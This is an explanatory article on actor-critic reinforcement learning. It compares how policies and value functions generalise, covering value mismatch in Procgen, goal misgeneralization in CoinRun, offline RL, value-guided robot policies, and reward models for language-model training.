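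In the paper's example, the agent takes a single action and the episode ends. An easy environment gives a reward of 1 for the first action and 0.9 for the second, and a hard one gives 0.2 and 0. The two environments are equally common, and the first action is best in both. As the policy learns to choose it, the environments' values approach 1 and 0.2, so a value estimate shared by both approaches their average, 0.6. The advantage of each action is its reward minus this estimate.

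| Environment | Action | Reward | Advantage with the shared value | Advantage with separate values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | First | 1 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Easy | Second | 0.9 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| Hard | First | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Hard | Second | 0 | −0.6 | −0.2 |

Training with the shared value makes the wrong action more likely whenever the agent tries it in the easy environment, and makes the right action less likely whenever the agent takes it in the hard one. Liu and colleagues define the value mismatch as an environment's own value minus the shared value. Here it is +0.4 in the easy environment and −0.4 in the hard one.

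These errors cancel on average. Over the two environments, the first action has a mean advantage of 0 and the second −0.15, whichever values the critic uses. For this kind of one-step problem, Liu and colleagues prove that a policy trained with exact values of either kind eventually learns the best action with probability 1. With separate values, every update after some point makes the best action more likely, whereas with a shared value, some updates keep making it less likely, by amounts that become very small. The frequency of these updates approaches the share of experience from environments with below-average values, which is one half in the example.

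Noisier updates may not fully explain the effect of the shared value, because Liu and colleagues show that the total amount of noise does not determine how quickly a policy learns. In another one-step problem, they compared separate values with a baseline chosen to minimise the variance of the updates. After 1,000 updates, the average probability of the best action was 0.9998 with separate values and 0.978 with the minimum-variance baseline.

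The effect can be much smaller in longer episodes than in the one-step example, where none of the mismatch cancels. A mismatch that stays the same from step to step mostly cancels, as a uniformly low estimate does, leaving about 2% of it in the advantages. In the Ninja example, a critic that cannot tell the levels apart is off by 0.125 at the start. If that error stayed constant, it would shift the advantages by about 0.0025, compared with the 0.0098 that the agent loses by wasting a step. Liu and colleagues show that PPO's advantage estimates do not remove the mismatch in general, because it can change from state to state.

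They found signs of the effect in a simulated pole-balancing task with two strengths of gravity, which the agent could not observe directly. The shared critic's estimate for the starting state lay between the values for the two gravities. Agents whose critic had a separate output for each gravity earned returns close to the maximum of 200, while agents with the shared critic scored lower and less consistently. Separate outputs made no systematic difference when both environments had the same gravity. Extra outputs also did not help when all the experience went to the same one, so the benefit did not come from having more outputs.

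### Telling only the critic which level it is in

Liu and colleagues' remedy is to give the critic, but not the actor, an arbitrary index number that identifies the current training level. They tested two designs. The multihead critic has a separate value output for each level. The FiLM critic has one output but rescales and shifts the features that feed into it, using adjustments learned for each level. On Procgen, the actor and critic shared a trunk in both designs.

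Liu and colleagues trained the agents for 25 million steps on 200 levels per game and tested them on 600 unseen levels per game, with 10 runs per method. Both sets were half easy levels and half hard ones. Compared with the ordinary shared critic, FiLM raised the average score on unseen levels by 21.2% and the multihead critic raised it by 40.8%. Each design improved the mean score in 14 of the 16 games. In BossFight, for example, the score rose from 4.4 to 7.4 with FiLM and 9.0 with the multihead critic. Neither design made much difference in Heist or Plunder.

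The improvements on the training levels were smaller, at 16.5% and 24.2%. Part of the benefit on unseen levels therefore comes from learning the games better, but the agents also seem to have transferred more of what they learned. The mixture of easy and hard levels may have increased the benefit, since it makes values differ more between levels than the usual protocol does.

Late in training, both designs also had lower value errors than the shared critic in 11 games. Raileanu and Fergus had found the opposite relationship between value error and scores on unseen levels. The two findings are compatible if those scores depend on how the critic achieves its accuracy. An index identifies the level for the critic directly, so training puts less pressure on the shared trunk to extract that information from the image and expose the policy to it.

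This mechanism would differ from value mismatch, and the Procgen experiment does not distinguish between the two. A critic trained on 200 levels can often recognise a level from its appearance, as in Ninja, so it does not have to average values across levels. Measuring the level-specific information in the trunk with and without the index would show how much each mechanism contributes.

Results on BipedalWalker, a task with a simulated two-legged robot, provide clearer evidence that the index can help through the advantages alone. The actor and critic had separate networks, so the critic could not change the actor's features directly. Liu and colleagues trained the agents on 100 terrains, 90 of them difficult, and tested them on 100 new terrains with the same mix. The mean test return was 90.7 with the shared critic, 155.6 with FiLM and 190.4 with the multihead critic. Making the shared critic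 about five times larger did not produce the same improvement. The better returns could come from more accurate advantages at each update, from the different experience that the improving policy then collected, or from both.

Liu and colleagues also tried giving the terrain index to both the actor and the multihead critic. Returns collapsed on both the training terrains and the new ones. A new terrain has no valid index, so they ran the actor with each training index in turn and averaged the results. The invalid index could explain a poor result on new terrains, but not the collapse on the training terrains, where the index was correct. The experiment doesn't explain that collapse, and it covers only one task. Still, it shows that giving the actor extra information can ruin training even when giving it to the critic alone improves training.

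The multihead result also suggests that an actor can generalise without a critic that does, though this is an inference because Liu and colleagues discard the critic after training and do not test it on new levels. With 200 training levels, the multihead critic has 200 value outputs and none for a new level. Its outputs could be averaged, or one could be chosen, but none was trained to predict value there. Yet actors trained with this critic did better on unseen levels than actors trained with a critic that can produce an estimate for any image. In a new level, the multihead agent can still pick actions with its policy, but it has no value estimates of its own for comparing them.

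## A case where actor and critic aim at different things

Langosco and colleagues compared the actor and critic of a trained CoinRun agent. Unlike a multihead critic, this critic could still estimate values in unfamiliar levels. When the researchers changed the levels so that features that had always occurred together no longer did, the actor moved past the place where the critic's value estimate was highest.

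### The agent and the moved coin

The agent trained with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels of the hard version of CoinRun. Its actor and critic shared convolutional layers, followed by separate layers for each. The network received one image at a time and had no memory of earlier ones.

The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. According to *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the game, a level ends when the player dies, collects the coin or has used 1,000 steps. Reaching the wall does not end a level, but in training, collecting the coin next to it did.

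For the test, Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the right-hand end.

An agent that ignores the coin will still often collect it, because the coin may lie in its path. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent on the same number of levels for the same number of steps and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a simple program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right. The trained agent's small lead may be because it avoids monsters and lava better. In one level, the trained agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it while the coin was visible behind it.

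In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found the same behaviour with a different actor-critic algorithm, V-MPO, and a network that did have a memory. The agent's reward, averaged over 10 training runs, was nearly the same when they made the coin invisible, so it seems to have collected visible coins mostly by accident. In a similar comparison, Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed visible coins somewhat less often than invisible ones. Their actor may have responded to the coin, but far too weakly to seek it out reliably.

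### What raises the critic's estimate

The actor's behaviour alone does not show whether the critic had learned to value the coin. If the critic had, the agent would have had a correct estimate of where the reward was, but its policy did not act on it. To find out, Langosco and colleagues recorded the critic's output for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without.

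The critic's average output was much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, even when the coin was not there. The coin made no discernible difference at any stage, so the critic had also failed to generalise.

The critic's high output at the end of a level was justified during training. Discounting explains only a small part of the rise in value over the level, since a reward of 10 that is 50 steps away is still worth about 9.5, as in Ninja. Most of the rise probably reflects the danger along the way. If, hypothetically, the player died in a quarter of its attempts, the value at the start would be about 7.1, while a player that had already reached the end would be almost certain to get its 10 points.

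A critic could learn to predict this rise from either the wall or the coin, because both appeared at the end of every training level. Using the coin rather than the wall would not reduce the squared error that the critic is trained to minimize.

Langosco and colleagues also tried to identify which parts of the image the critic's output depended on. They made an attribution map by calculating how much a small change in each pixel would change the output, and shading the image accordingly. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, and enemies and buzzsaws sometimes did too.

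The sign of each pixel in these maps should show whether it raises or lowers the estimate. But buzzsaws, which kill the player, sometimes appeared to raise it, so the researchers looked only at the size of the effect. They concluded that the wall seemed more important than the coin, but that the coin might still matter somewhat. This is compatible with the test on 950 images, which compares averages, because a coin that raised the estimate in some images and lowered it in others could leave the average unchanged.

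### A wall the player can pass through

As long as the end wall is solid, "go to the wall" and "go right" lead to the same behaviour. So far, the actor and the critic seem to agree, since the player runs to the end of the level, where the critic's output is highest. Langosco and colleagues separated the two goals by letting the player pass through the wall.

They reasoned that an actor that shared the critic's objective would stop at the wall or turn back after passing through it. The player reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. In an episode they present as typical, the critic's output peaked around step 35, when the player was just left of the wall, and was lower once the player had passed it.

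The count of 114 is strong evidence about the actor. The evidence about the critic is weaker because the published curve of its output covers only one episode. The 950 images support the first half of that curve, where the output rises towards the end of the level, but they come from ordinary levels and so provide no evidence about the other side of the wall.

Langosco and colleagues concluded that the actor's objective was to move right and the critic's was to reach the wall. They called the actor's objective a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy", meaning that the critic had learned an unreliable substitute for the coin and the actor had learned an unreliable substitute for the critic's objective.

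### The advantage of crossing the wall

The conflict is easier to see as an advantage calculation. The following numbers are invented, and they are in game points, whereas the real agent trained on rescaled rewards. Suppose the critic's output is 9 just before the wall and 5 just after it. Crossing earns no reward, so the one-step advantage estimate is

$$\delta_{\text{cross}} = 0 + 0.999 \times 5 - 9 \approx -4.$$

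If the player stays where it is, the output remains 9 and the estimate is

$$\delta_{\text{stay}} = 0 + 0.999 \times 9 - 9 \approx -0.01.$$

In training, an estimate of −4 would make the action less likely. The critic's outputs therefore favour staying at the wall, but the actor crosses it every time.

However, the actor never received this signal, because Langosco and colleagues introduced the permeable wall after training, when the network's weights no longer changed. The actor did not learn to override the critic during training either, because the wall was solid then and the agent never crossed it. The calculation shows how the critic would begin to change the actor if training continued in the new levels.

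It also shows that the critic's predictions are wrong. They should reflect the current policy, which always crosses the wall. If 5 were the correct value on the far side, the correct value just before the wall would be $0.999 \times 5$, or about 5, and the advantage of crossing would be zero. At least one of the two estimates, 9 before the wall and 5 after it, must therefore be wrong. An accurate critic can give a large negative advantage to an action that the policy rarely takes, but not to one it always takes. If the coin lies far behind the player and the player never turns back, both estimates should be close to zero.

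If training continued with a permeable wall, the critic would lower its estimate for positions before the wall towards the reward the player actually collects, while the actor would become less likely to cross. The first correction removes the reason for the second, so the actor might learn to stop at the wall or keep crossing it, depending on whether the actor or the critic learned faster.

### Whether the two parts have different goals

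The experiment clearly shows that the actor and the critic came to depend on different features of the level. It is less clear that they had different goals, because each part's output has a simpler explanation.

If a critic's objective is whatever it values most highly, this critic's objective was the end of the level, next to the wall. But a critic that had only learned to predict reward would give the same outputs. In training, a player at the wall was about to collect the coin, so the critic had correctly learned to expect reward there. After the coin moved, that prediction was false. We can describe the critic as valuing walls or as wrongly predicting a coin beside every wall. Both descriptions imply the same outputs, so we could not choose between them by measuring more outputs.

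The actor's behaviour also follows from its training, because moving right was a good action almost everywhere in almost every level, including the last few steps before the coin. A policy can therefore do well by moving right whenever the way is clear, whether or not the wall is in view. The wall is more useful to the critic, because the value rises towards the end of the level and the wall shows that the end is near. The same asymmetry appears in Ninja, but here the critic seems to have relied on the wall instead of the background colour.

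On this account, the actor and critic differ because they were trained to produce different outputs. Langosco and colleagues instead attribute the difference to inductive biases, meaning that the two parts tend to learn different kinds of pattern from the same data. Their experiment does not separate these explanations, but it does show that the divergence can occur within a single network. The critic's output depended on the wall, so the shared features must have contained information about it, and the actor had access to those features too.

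The permeable wall test also doesn't fully settle which goal the actor learned. If the actor had learned to go to the wall and stay there, it could have done so in training by continuing to press right against the solid wall. In the test, the same action carries the player through. The first crossing is therefore consistent with either goal, and only the player's failure to turn back is evidence against "go to the wall".

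Even that failure may have another explanation, because neither the actor nor the critic had trained on any state beyond the wall. The wall had always been to the player's right, so the actor had not been trained to return to a wall on its left. The network also had no memory, so once the wall left the screen, nothing in its input showed that the player had passed it. An actor that had learned to approach walls might therefore still run on. The critic's lower output beyond the wall is also ambiguous, since it may reflect the player's distance from the wall or be an arbitrary response to an unfamiliar image.

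The tests with moved coins are evidence against this alternative for the actor, but only as it applies to the coin. In many test levels, the coin lay ahead of the player in familiar surroundings, and the actor still made little or no effort to collect it, despite plenty of practice there at jumping and avoiding enemies. No comparable test placed an end wall anywhere but the far right of a level. Such a test would show whether the actor approaches the wall or just moves right.

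Calling the actor's objective a proxy for the critic's also needs some qualification, because the actor learned from the coin directly as well as from the critic. With the settings used, the coin's reward enters the advantage estimate with a weight that shrinks by a factor of about 0.949 for each step before the coin, to about 35% at 20 steps and 7% at 50 steps. Near the end of a level, the reward therefore directly reinforced moving right. Further back, the actor depended mainly on changes in the critic's estimates, which also rose as the player moved right. Because both signals reinforced the same action, the actor could have learned to move right even from a critic that tracked the coin perfectly.

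Langosco and colleagues similarly note that an agent could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true value function. An accurate critic can correct the actor only in situations that occur during training. If the coin is always at the right-hand end, a critic that tracks coins and a critic that tracks walls produce the same advantages.

### Moving the coin in a few training levels

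If the agent went right because the coin was always at the end of the level in training, occasionally placing it elsewhere should change its behaviour. Langosco and colleagues trained more agents, placing the coin randomly in some of the training levels. They counted how often each agent reached the end of a test level without getting the coin, and counted deaths and getting stuck separately as failures of capability. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agent pursue the wrong goal much less often, and higher percentages reduced this failure further.

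This result shows that the network could recognise a coin away from the wall. The original agent ignored the coin because its training gave it no incentive to do otherwise.

Surprisingly few levels were enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy can pursue the wrong goal and still be close to optimal if the levels where that goal fails are rare enough. In CoinRun, Armstrong and colleagues' agent missed about 41% of moved coins. An agent with that failure rate would lose only 0.8% of the available reward if 2% of its training levels had moved coins.

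The rules of the game may explain why such a small loss had a large effect. A player that collects the coin finishes quickly, but one that misses it and waits at the wall stays in the level until the limit of 1,000 steps. Suppose an ordinary level takes 50 steps, and that out of 1,000 levels, 20 have moved coins and the player misses the coin in about 8 of those. Those 8 levels take 8,000 steps, while the other 992 take 49,600. About 14% of the agent's experience would then come from levels where it missed the coin, and much of that would be spent at a wall with no reward. Langosco and colleagues did not test this explanation.

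The same experience should also teach the critic to assign a low value to a wall without a coin. The published results cover only these agents' behaviour, so it is unknown whether the critic's output began to depend on the coin and, if it did, whether this happened before or after the actor changed.

Other tasks needed more variety than CoinRun. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents with PPO on simple grid mazes. In two of the tasks, the agents stopped pursuing the wrong goal only when about 10% of levels distinguished it from the right one. In a third, the threshold was about 1%. Langosco and colleagues did not try percentages between 0 and 2 in CoinRun, so a share below 2% might have worked there. In their Maze experiment, they placed the cheese at random within a region around the upper right corner. The agent kept using the corner as a substitute for the cheese until that region was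 quite large.

Shah and colleagues placed the coin at random within only the last 20% of each training level, and the resulting agent still collected coins anywhere in the test levels. Even this small variation means that moving right no longer always leads to the coin, because a player can run past it.

### Tests of critics in other games

Langosco and colleagues tested the critic only in CoinRun, not in Maze or the game with keys and chests, and they changed only the coin and the wall. They report how many images and episodes they used in these tests, but not how many separately trained agents these came from. It is therefore uncertain how often an actor and a critic diverge in this way.

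The maze would be a useful comparison. In CoinRun, moving right is nearly always correct, so the actor can do well by learning to move right. In a maze, the path to the upper right corner often leads down or left, so the actor has to account for the walls and its own position. If this requires the actor to represent where it is going, its apparent goal might match the critic's more closely.

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have repeated the CoinRun critic tests or run similar ones on another agent known to pursue the wrong goal. Later research on goal misgeneralization has mostly examined behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, for example, measured the return their agents earned in levels where the right and wrong goals conflict.

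In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 PPO agents to find objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. In an analysis of 108 of these agents, a single score for each object correctly predicted which object the agents chose more often in about 90% of pairs not used to calculate the scores. The actors therefore had fairly consistent preferences, even between objects that had never appeared together in training. The scores come only from the agents' choices, but every agent also had a value output on top of a shared trunk, so researchers could check whether the critic ranks the objects in the same order.

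The closest recent work on critics is *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026). It studies a PPO agent in Crafter, a simple survival game with 22 achievements, such as making tools and mining a diamond. The agent receives 1 point the first time it completes each achievement in an episode, and gains or loses 0.1 when its health changes. After training the agent for 10 billion steps, Naderi and colleagues took recorded situations, changed one or two details and compared the critic's outputs.

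| Item | Situation that should have the highest value | Situations tested | Critic ranked it highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | A diamond is in view and the agent has an iron pickaxe | 3,483 | 95.6% |
| Iron | Iron is in view and the agent has a stone pickaxe | 6,567 | 87.7% |
| Plant | The plant is ripe | 1,883 | 99.3% |

In the first two tests, the alternatives lacked the resource, the pickaxe or both. The critic's output therefore depended on whether the agent could use what was in view. The CoinRun critic, by contrast, responded the same way whether or not the only source of reward was visible.

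The training data can explain this difference. In Crafter, every episode has a new map, and an agent can come across a diamond before it has the right pickaxe. A critic that gave every visible diamond a high value would make errors that training could correct. In CoinRun, a critic that relied on the wall made no such errors during training. Critics can evidently learn the value of specific objects when their training requires it. The Crafter tests cover only one trained agent and do not show what happens when a correlation first breaks after training. They also use situations from just before the agent collected the item, when the item's value should be easiest to recognise.

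Crafter also offers a rough comparison between the critic and the actor. In 69% of 10,000 recorded episodes, the agent ended the game by walking into lava. This brings no penalty, while staying alive with little left to achieve risks further losses of health. Because the episode ends with no reward, the one-step advantage of entering the lava is

$$\delta_{\text{lava}} = 0 - V(s) = -V(s).$$

The critic's estimate just before the lava was negative in about 72% of cases, which favoured the step the actor took. In the other 28%, it was zero or positive and did not favour the step. Some of those deaths may have been accidents, and others may reflect small errors in estimates close to zero. When Naderi and colleagues trained another agent with a 2-point penalty for dying, it no longer walked into lava in this way. The original agent's actor and critic mostly agreed about a behaviour that had been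 available throughout training, whereas in CoinRun the actor and critic disagreed about a wall the agent had never passed.

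## Where value estimates carry over better than policies

The Procgen evidence suggests that critics depend more than policies on details of their training levels, but it does not show that critics always generalise worse. In offline reinforcement learning, robotics and language-model training, researchers have improved a policy by correcting its choices with a separately learned estimate of how good those choices are. These estimates score particular actions or whole answers, whereas PPO's critic estimates the state value $V$.

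### Separating the value function from the policy

An offline agent learns from a fixed dataset of recorded experience, without acting in its environment during training. When such agents do badly, researchers have usually blamed the value function. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) considered two other explanations in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* Policy extraction, the step that derives a policy from the value function, may fail to use much of the information the value function contains. Or the policy may be accurate in the recorded states but wrong in the states the agent reaches when it acts.

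To separate learning the value function from deriving a policy from it, the study used algorithms that train the value function first and the policy afterwards, so the policy cannot affect the value function. It varied the amount of data used to train each one independently. If performance rises with more data for the value function but not with more data for the policy, the value function is limiting the agent. The study covered eight environments, including mazes, simulated walking robots and robot arms, and took 15,488 training runs.

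How the policy was extracted from the value function often mattered more than how the value function was trained. One common extraction method, advantage-weighted regression (AWR), copies the recorded actions but gives each a weight of $e^{\alpha(Q-V)}$, where $\alpha$ controls how strongly the method favours actions with high advantages. Another, DDPG+BC, moves the policy towards actions with a higher $Q$ while discouraging it from straying too far from the recorded ones. On a simulated walker, AWR averaged a score of 99 and DDPG+BC averaged 191, even though both used the same value functions, trained by implicit Q-learning (IQL).

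DDPG+BC did about as well as AWR or better in 15 of 16 combinations of task and value-learning algorithm. Park and colleagues suggest that AWR does worse partly because a few actions can dominate its training. An action with a weight of $e^{10}$ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a weight of $e^{2}$.

The value function was the main obstacle in one maze task with long routes and a reward only at the goal. All three extraction methods scored between 12 and 24 with IQL, but zero with a simpler value-learning algorithm.

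### Errors in the states an agent reaches by itself

To study the policy in new states, Park and colleagues measured how far its actions were from those of an expert policy $\pi^*$:

$$\text{error} = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[(\pi(s)-\pi^*(s))^2\right].$$

They calculated this error over three sets of states: the training data, held-out data from the same source, and the states the agent visited when it ran. Then they let offline agents continue training with new experience on six tasks. In many of the tasks, the error fell in the states the agent visited but stayed flat in the other two sets. The error in visited states was also the best predictor of performance. Apparently, the offline agents had already learned nearly all they could about the recorded states, and lost reward mainly because they acted badly in other states.

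This measurement covers only the policy. The additional experience can also improve the value function, so a policy's mistakes in new states might come from bad guidance rather than a failure to generalise. Another experiment shows that policies can fail to generalise even when no value function guides them. Park and colleagues trained policies to imitate recorded actions in a maze, using two coordinate systems that contained the same information. The policies had nearly identical errors on training and held-out data, but one was much more accurate in the states it visited and performed much better.

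The most direct evidence in favour of value functions comes from using one to correct the policy at run time. After training, Park and colleagues froze the value function and shifted each action that the policy chose in the direction that raised $Q$ fastest:

$$a \leftarrow a + \beta\,\nabla_a Q(s,a).$$

Suppose an action is a single number, the policy outputs 0.2, and $Q$ in this state is $-(a-0.5)^2$, which is highest at 0.5. The slope at 0.2 is 0.6, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the action becomes $0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.26$. Corrections like this improved on plain IQL in many of the eight tasks tested, often by a large margin. So did continuing to train the policy against the frozen value function as the agent ran. The value functions must have contained useful information that the policies had not learned.

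The correction depends only on how $Q$ differs between actions in the current state. An error shared by all actions does not affect it, so value estimates can be far too high or too low in an unfamiliar state and still improve the action. The correction also applies in familiar states, where it may make up for poor policy extraction. The results do not show how much of the improvement came from each kind of state.

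### Imitation and value learning on unseen Procgen levels

In those experiments, the new states usually belonged to the same environment as the data. Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024), in *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead tested offline agents on new Procgen levels. They recorded one million steps of play by trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each game. They used this data to train agents with behavioural cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, and with several other methods, three of which (BCQ, CQL and IQL) learn action values.

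Behavioural cloning scored higher than all three on both the training levels and the new ones, though PPO agents that had played the games themselves did better still. Cloning won when the recordings came from an expert, which might be expected because there are few bad actions to avoid, and also when half the data came from a weaker PPO agent that scored half as much as the expert.

These results are less damaging to value functions than they seem. With the mixed data, the gap between training and test scores was, on average, similar for all methods. The value-based methods already scored lower on the training levels, so they did worse on new levels because they had learned less from the data, not because their scores dropped more. Mediratta and colleagues also measured only the agents' scores, so a low score could come from either an inaccurate value function or a poorly extracted policy.

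When the researchers trained and tested agents on a single level with mixed data, the value-based methods did as well as imitation or better in most games. One possible reason for the reversal is that training on 200 levels brings back the problem of hidden level length, as in Ninja, and an imitator can ignore that problem. But the amount of data per level changed too. The single-level datasets each contained 100,000 episodes, while the 200-level datasets contained one million steps, or about 5,000 per level.

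More varied data helped both kinds of method. When Mediratta and colleagues kept the dataset at one million steps but drew it from up to 100,000 levels, imitation and BCQ both scored considerably higher on new levels. Collecting ten million steps from the same 200 levels raised scores only slightly and left the generalisation gap almost unchanged. Park and colleagues also found that, within single environments, data from a noisier expert, which made more mistakes but visited more states, generally produced better agents. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) adds variety by training agents in episodes generated by a learned model of the game, and reports higher scores than offline reinforcement learning on new levels of seven Procgen games.

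### When a wrong value function still generalises

Offline algorithms often deliberately underestimate values, because an action missing from the data might otherwise receive an unrealistically high value. Some researchers have suspected that this pessimism harms generalisation. *Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2026) argues that the amount of pessimism matters less than whether the algorithm applies it consistently across equivalent situations.

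One example is a two-jointed robot arm that has to bring its hand to the centre of a circle. During training, the shoulder is at one of four points on the circle, a quarter turn apart. During testing, it can be anywhere on the circle. Rotating the whole scene doesn't change which joint movements are best or the return they lead to, so an ideal value function would give the same action values in every rotated version.

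Weltevrede and colleagues prove that very wide networks can learn an optimal policy for new situations from pessimistic value targets. The policy is optimal with high probability if the targets are the same in all the rotated training situations and the best action's value exceeds the others by a large enough margin. The required margin does not depend on how pessimistic the targets are, so values of −92 and −94 can work as well as true values of 8 and 6, provided the same values apply in every rotation and a lead of 2 is enough.

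They also prove that slightly pessimistic targets can generalise worse than extremely pessimistic ones, because the slightly pessimistic ones break the symmetry. Both sets of targets give optimal behaviour in training, so the problem does not show up in training scores. In experiments with ordinary networks on the robot arm, symmetric targets still produced nearly optimal test behaviour when the values were too low by about ten times the maximum return. With asymmetric targets, test performance fell as pessimism increased.

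The dataset can break the symmetry by accident. If it contains many different actions for one shoulder position and few for another, a pessimistic algorithm lowers the values unevenly. Narrow data can damage a value function in this way even if its ranking is correct in every recorded state. Weltevrede and colleagues had most success correcting for this during policy extraction, by training the policy to give consistent outputs for rotated copies of the same situation.

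### Choosing among a robot's proposed actions

*Steering Your Generalists* (Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues, 2024) used a value function to improve generalist robot policies without changing them. The policies were trained to imitate demonstrations of many tasks and to follow written instructions. At each step, the policy proposed up to 50 actions, and a separate network estimated $Q$ for each. In the real-world tests, the robot carried out the action with the highest estimate.

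The value network learned from 45,000 demonstrations on one type of robot and 130,000 on another. Each step had a reward of −1, except the last three of each demonstration, which had a reward of 0, so actions that led to success sooner had higher values.

The researchers ran 40 real-world trials in each of three scenes, with and without the value network. The object combinations were not in the training data, and two of the scenes also changed the table.

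| Scene | Policy alone | Policy with value network |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar table | 22.5% | 35% |
| Familiar table, lowered by an inch | 32.5% | 62.5% |
| Unfamiliar table | 17.5% | 35% |

Overall, the success rate rose from 24% (29 of 120 trials) to 44% (53 of 120). The value network helped most with timing and precision. For example, the policy alone tended to drop a mushroom too early, while the value network favoured keeping the gripper closed until the mushroom was over the cloth.

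The table shows that the value network's rankings remained useful under moderate changes. Each scene involved different objects and tasks, and there were few trials, so the table doesn't show whether the benefit grows with the size of the change. Nakamoto and colleagues expect limited benefits with completely new objects or instructions, because the value network was trained on data from only two types of robot.

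Simulated tests help explain the improvement. When the task was to put an aubergine in a basket, one policy succeeded 49% of the time alone and 84% with the value network. Choosing at random among the policy's proposals left the rate at 49%, so the gain came from the value network's ranking. When the proposals themselves were random, the robot never succeeded. Training the same policy further on one of the value network's two datasets lowered its average success rate over four simulated tasks from 30% to 22%, so the benefit did not come simply from more training on relevant data.

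This is evidence that a policy and a value function can make up for each other's weaknesses, not that the value function could replace the policy. The policy limits the choice to plausible actions, and the value network only has to rank them. Even this ranking became unreliable when there were too many proposals. With a value network trained with IQL, success in the aubergine task fell from 59% with 10 proposals to 35% with 100, worse than the policy alone. A larger set is more likely to include an action whose value the network badly overestimates, and the robot then chooses that action. The network used in the real-world tests, trained with a more conservative algorithm, was less sensitive to the number of proposals but also did worse with 100 than with 50.

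Nakamoto and colleagues also tested the actors trained alongside their value networks. These actors never succeeded in the two simulated tasks reported, because they kept the gripper open. The researchers attribute this to the form of the actor's output, a simple bell-shaped distribution that is poorly suited to choosing between fully open and fully closed. Because the actors had not learned the tasks in the first place, their failure does not show that the value networks generalised better.

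### Judging an answer and producing one

A value estimate might also carry over better because it is easier to learn. A person can often recognise a good summary without being able to write one. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that a similar gap helps explain how best to train language models on human preferences.

Swamy and colleagues compared two ways of training a policy to write summaries, using pairs of summaries labelled with the preferred one. The direct method trains the policy on these pairs. The two-stage method first trains a reward model on them to score summaries, then has the policy write new summaries and trains it on the highest-scoring ones. The second method cannot add any information about human preferences, since the reward model learns from the same pairs, and Swamy and colleagues prove that under idealised conditions both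 methods lead to the same policy. But in their experiments the two-stage method did better by 10 to 12 percentage points in comparisons judged by GPT-4o, even though both methods used the same starting model and training algorithm.

The best-supported of several explanations tested is that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. If so, training a reward model narrows the search to policies that do well by a simple standard. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries nearly as well as one the policy's size, which suggests that judging did not require the larger network.

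If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tried two such tasks. With two-word summaries, the longer route gained about one percentage point at most. It gained nothing in the other task, where the score depended on how many words a summary shared, in order, with a human-written reference. A perfect judge for that task would need to store the references, and anything that stored them could copy them out.

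Reward models may also be more accurate than policies on unfamiliar answers. Swamy and colleagues compared ordinary reward models with policies that score an answer by adding up the log-probabilities of its words. The reward models were more accurate on held-out pairs from the original data and better at selecting the best of many newly generated summaries. The methods ranked in the same order on both tests, so the reward models' advantage was already present on familiar kinds of answers and need not reflect any special ability to generalise.

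### Why a reward model is not a critic

Results about reward models apply to action values only if the whole answer counts as one action. The prompt $x$ is then the state, the answer $y$ is the action, and the episode ends at once. No later reward remains to be predicted, so

$$Q(x,y) = r(x,y).$$

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token is an action, the value of choosing one depends on how the policy will finish the answer. Suppose that after a certain opening, the policy has a 10% chance of writing an answer that the reward model scores 9, and otherwise writes one that it scores 1. The value of that opening is 1.8. If the policy improves and writes the better answer half the time, the value rises to 5, so a critic that estimates this value has to be updated. The reward model doesn't need updating because its scores for the two finished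 answers are still 9 and 1.

Swamy and colleagues analyse a form of reinforcement learning that also rewards varied output. The best policy in this setting gives each token a probability proportional to $e^{Q}$, so anyone who knows the action values for single tokens can compute the policy directly. Learning those values is therefore effectively as hard as learning the policy. The ease of judging whole answers is no reason to expect a token-by-token critic to be easier to learn than the policy, or to generalise better.

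### Which features of a task favour which part

When episode length is hidden, the policy carries over better than the critic, as in Ninja, especially if the critic estimates state values rather than action values. A state value is also the same whichever action the agent is considering, so it cannot correct the policy's choice without a way to predict what each action leads to. It may even be accurate for reasons that don't help the agent choose an action, as with the lock that displays its code. The successful corrections in Park and colleagues' tasks and on Nakamoto and colleagues' robots all used action values.

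Wide data coverage helps both policies and value functions, but mediocre actions are especially useful for training an action-value function, because it can learn from them which alternatives are worse. A policy trained to imitate all the data will copy some of these actions. If the data come only from an expert, the value function has fewer alternatives to compare, and imitation is hard to outperform. In the Procgen results, mediocre actions alone did not give value learning the advantage when the data were spread over many levels.

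A learned judge may be more reliable than the policy it evaluates when a good result is easy to recognise but hard to produce. This applies most clearly to finished answers. When a robot is halfway through a task, the value of an action depends on what the robot does next, so its critic also has to predict how the rest of the task will go.

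## Which part predicts what the agent will do

In a plain PPO agent, the policy alone chooses each action, so running the policy network on a new image trivially gives the best available prediction of the next action. This would be just as true if the policy acted at random.

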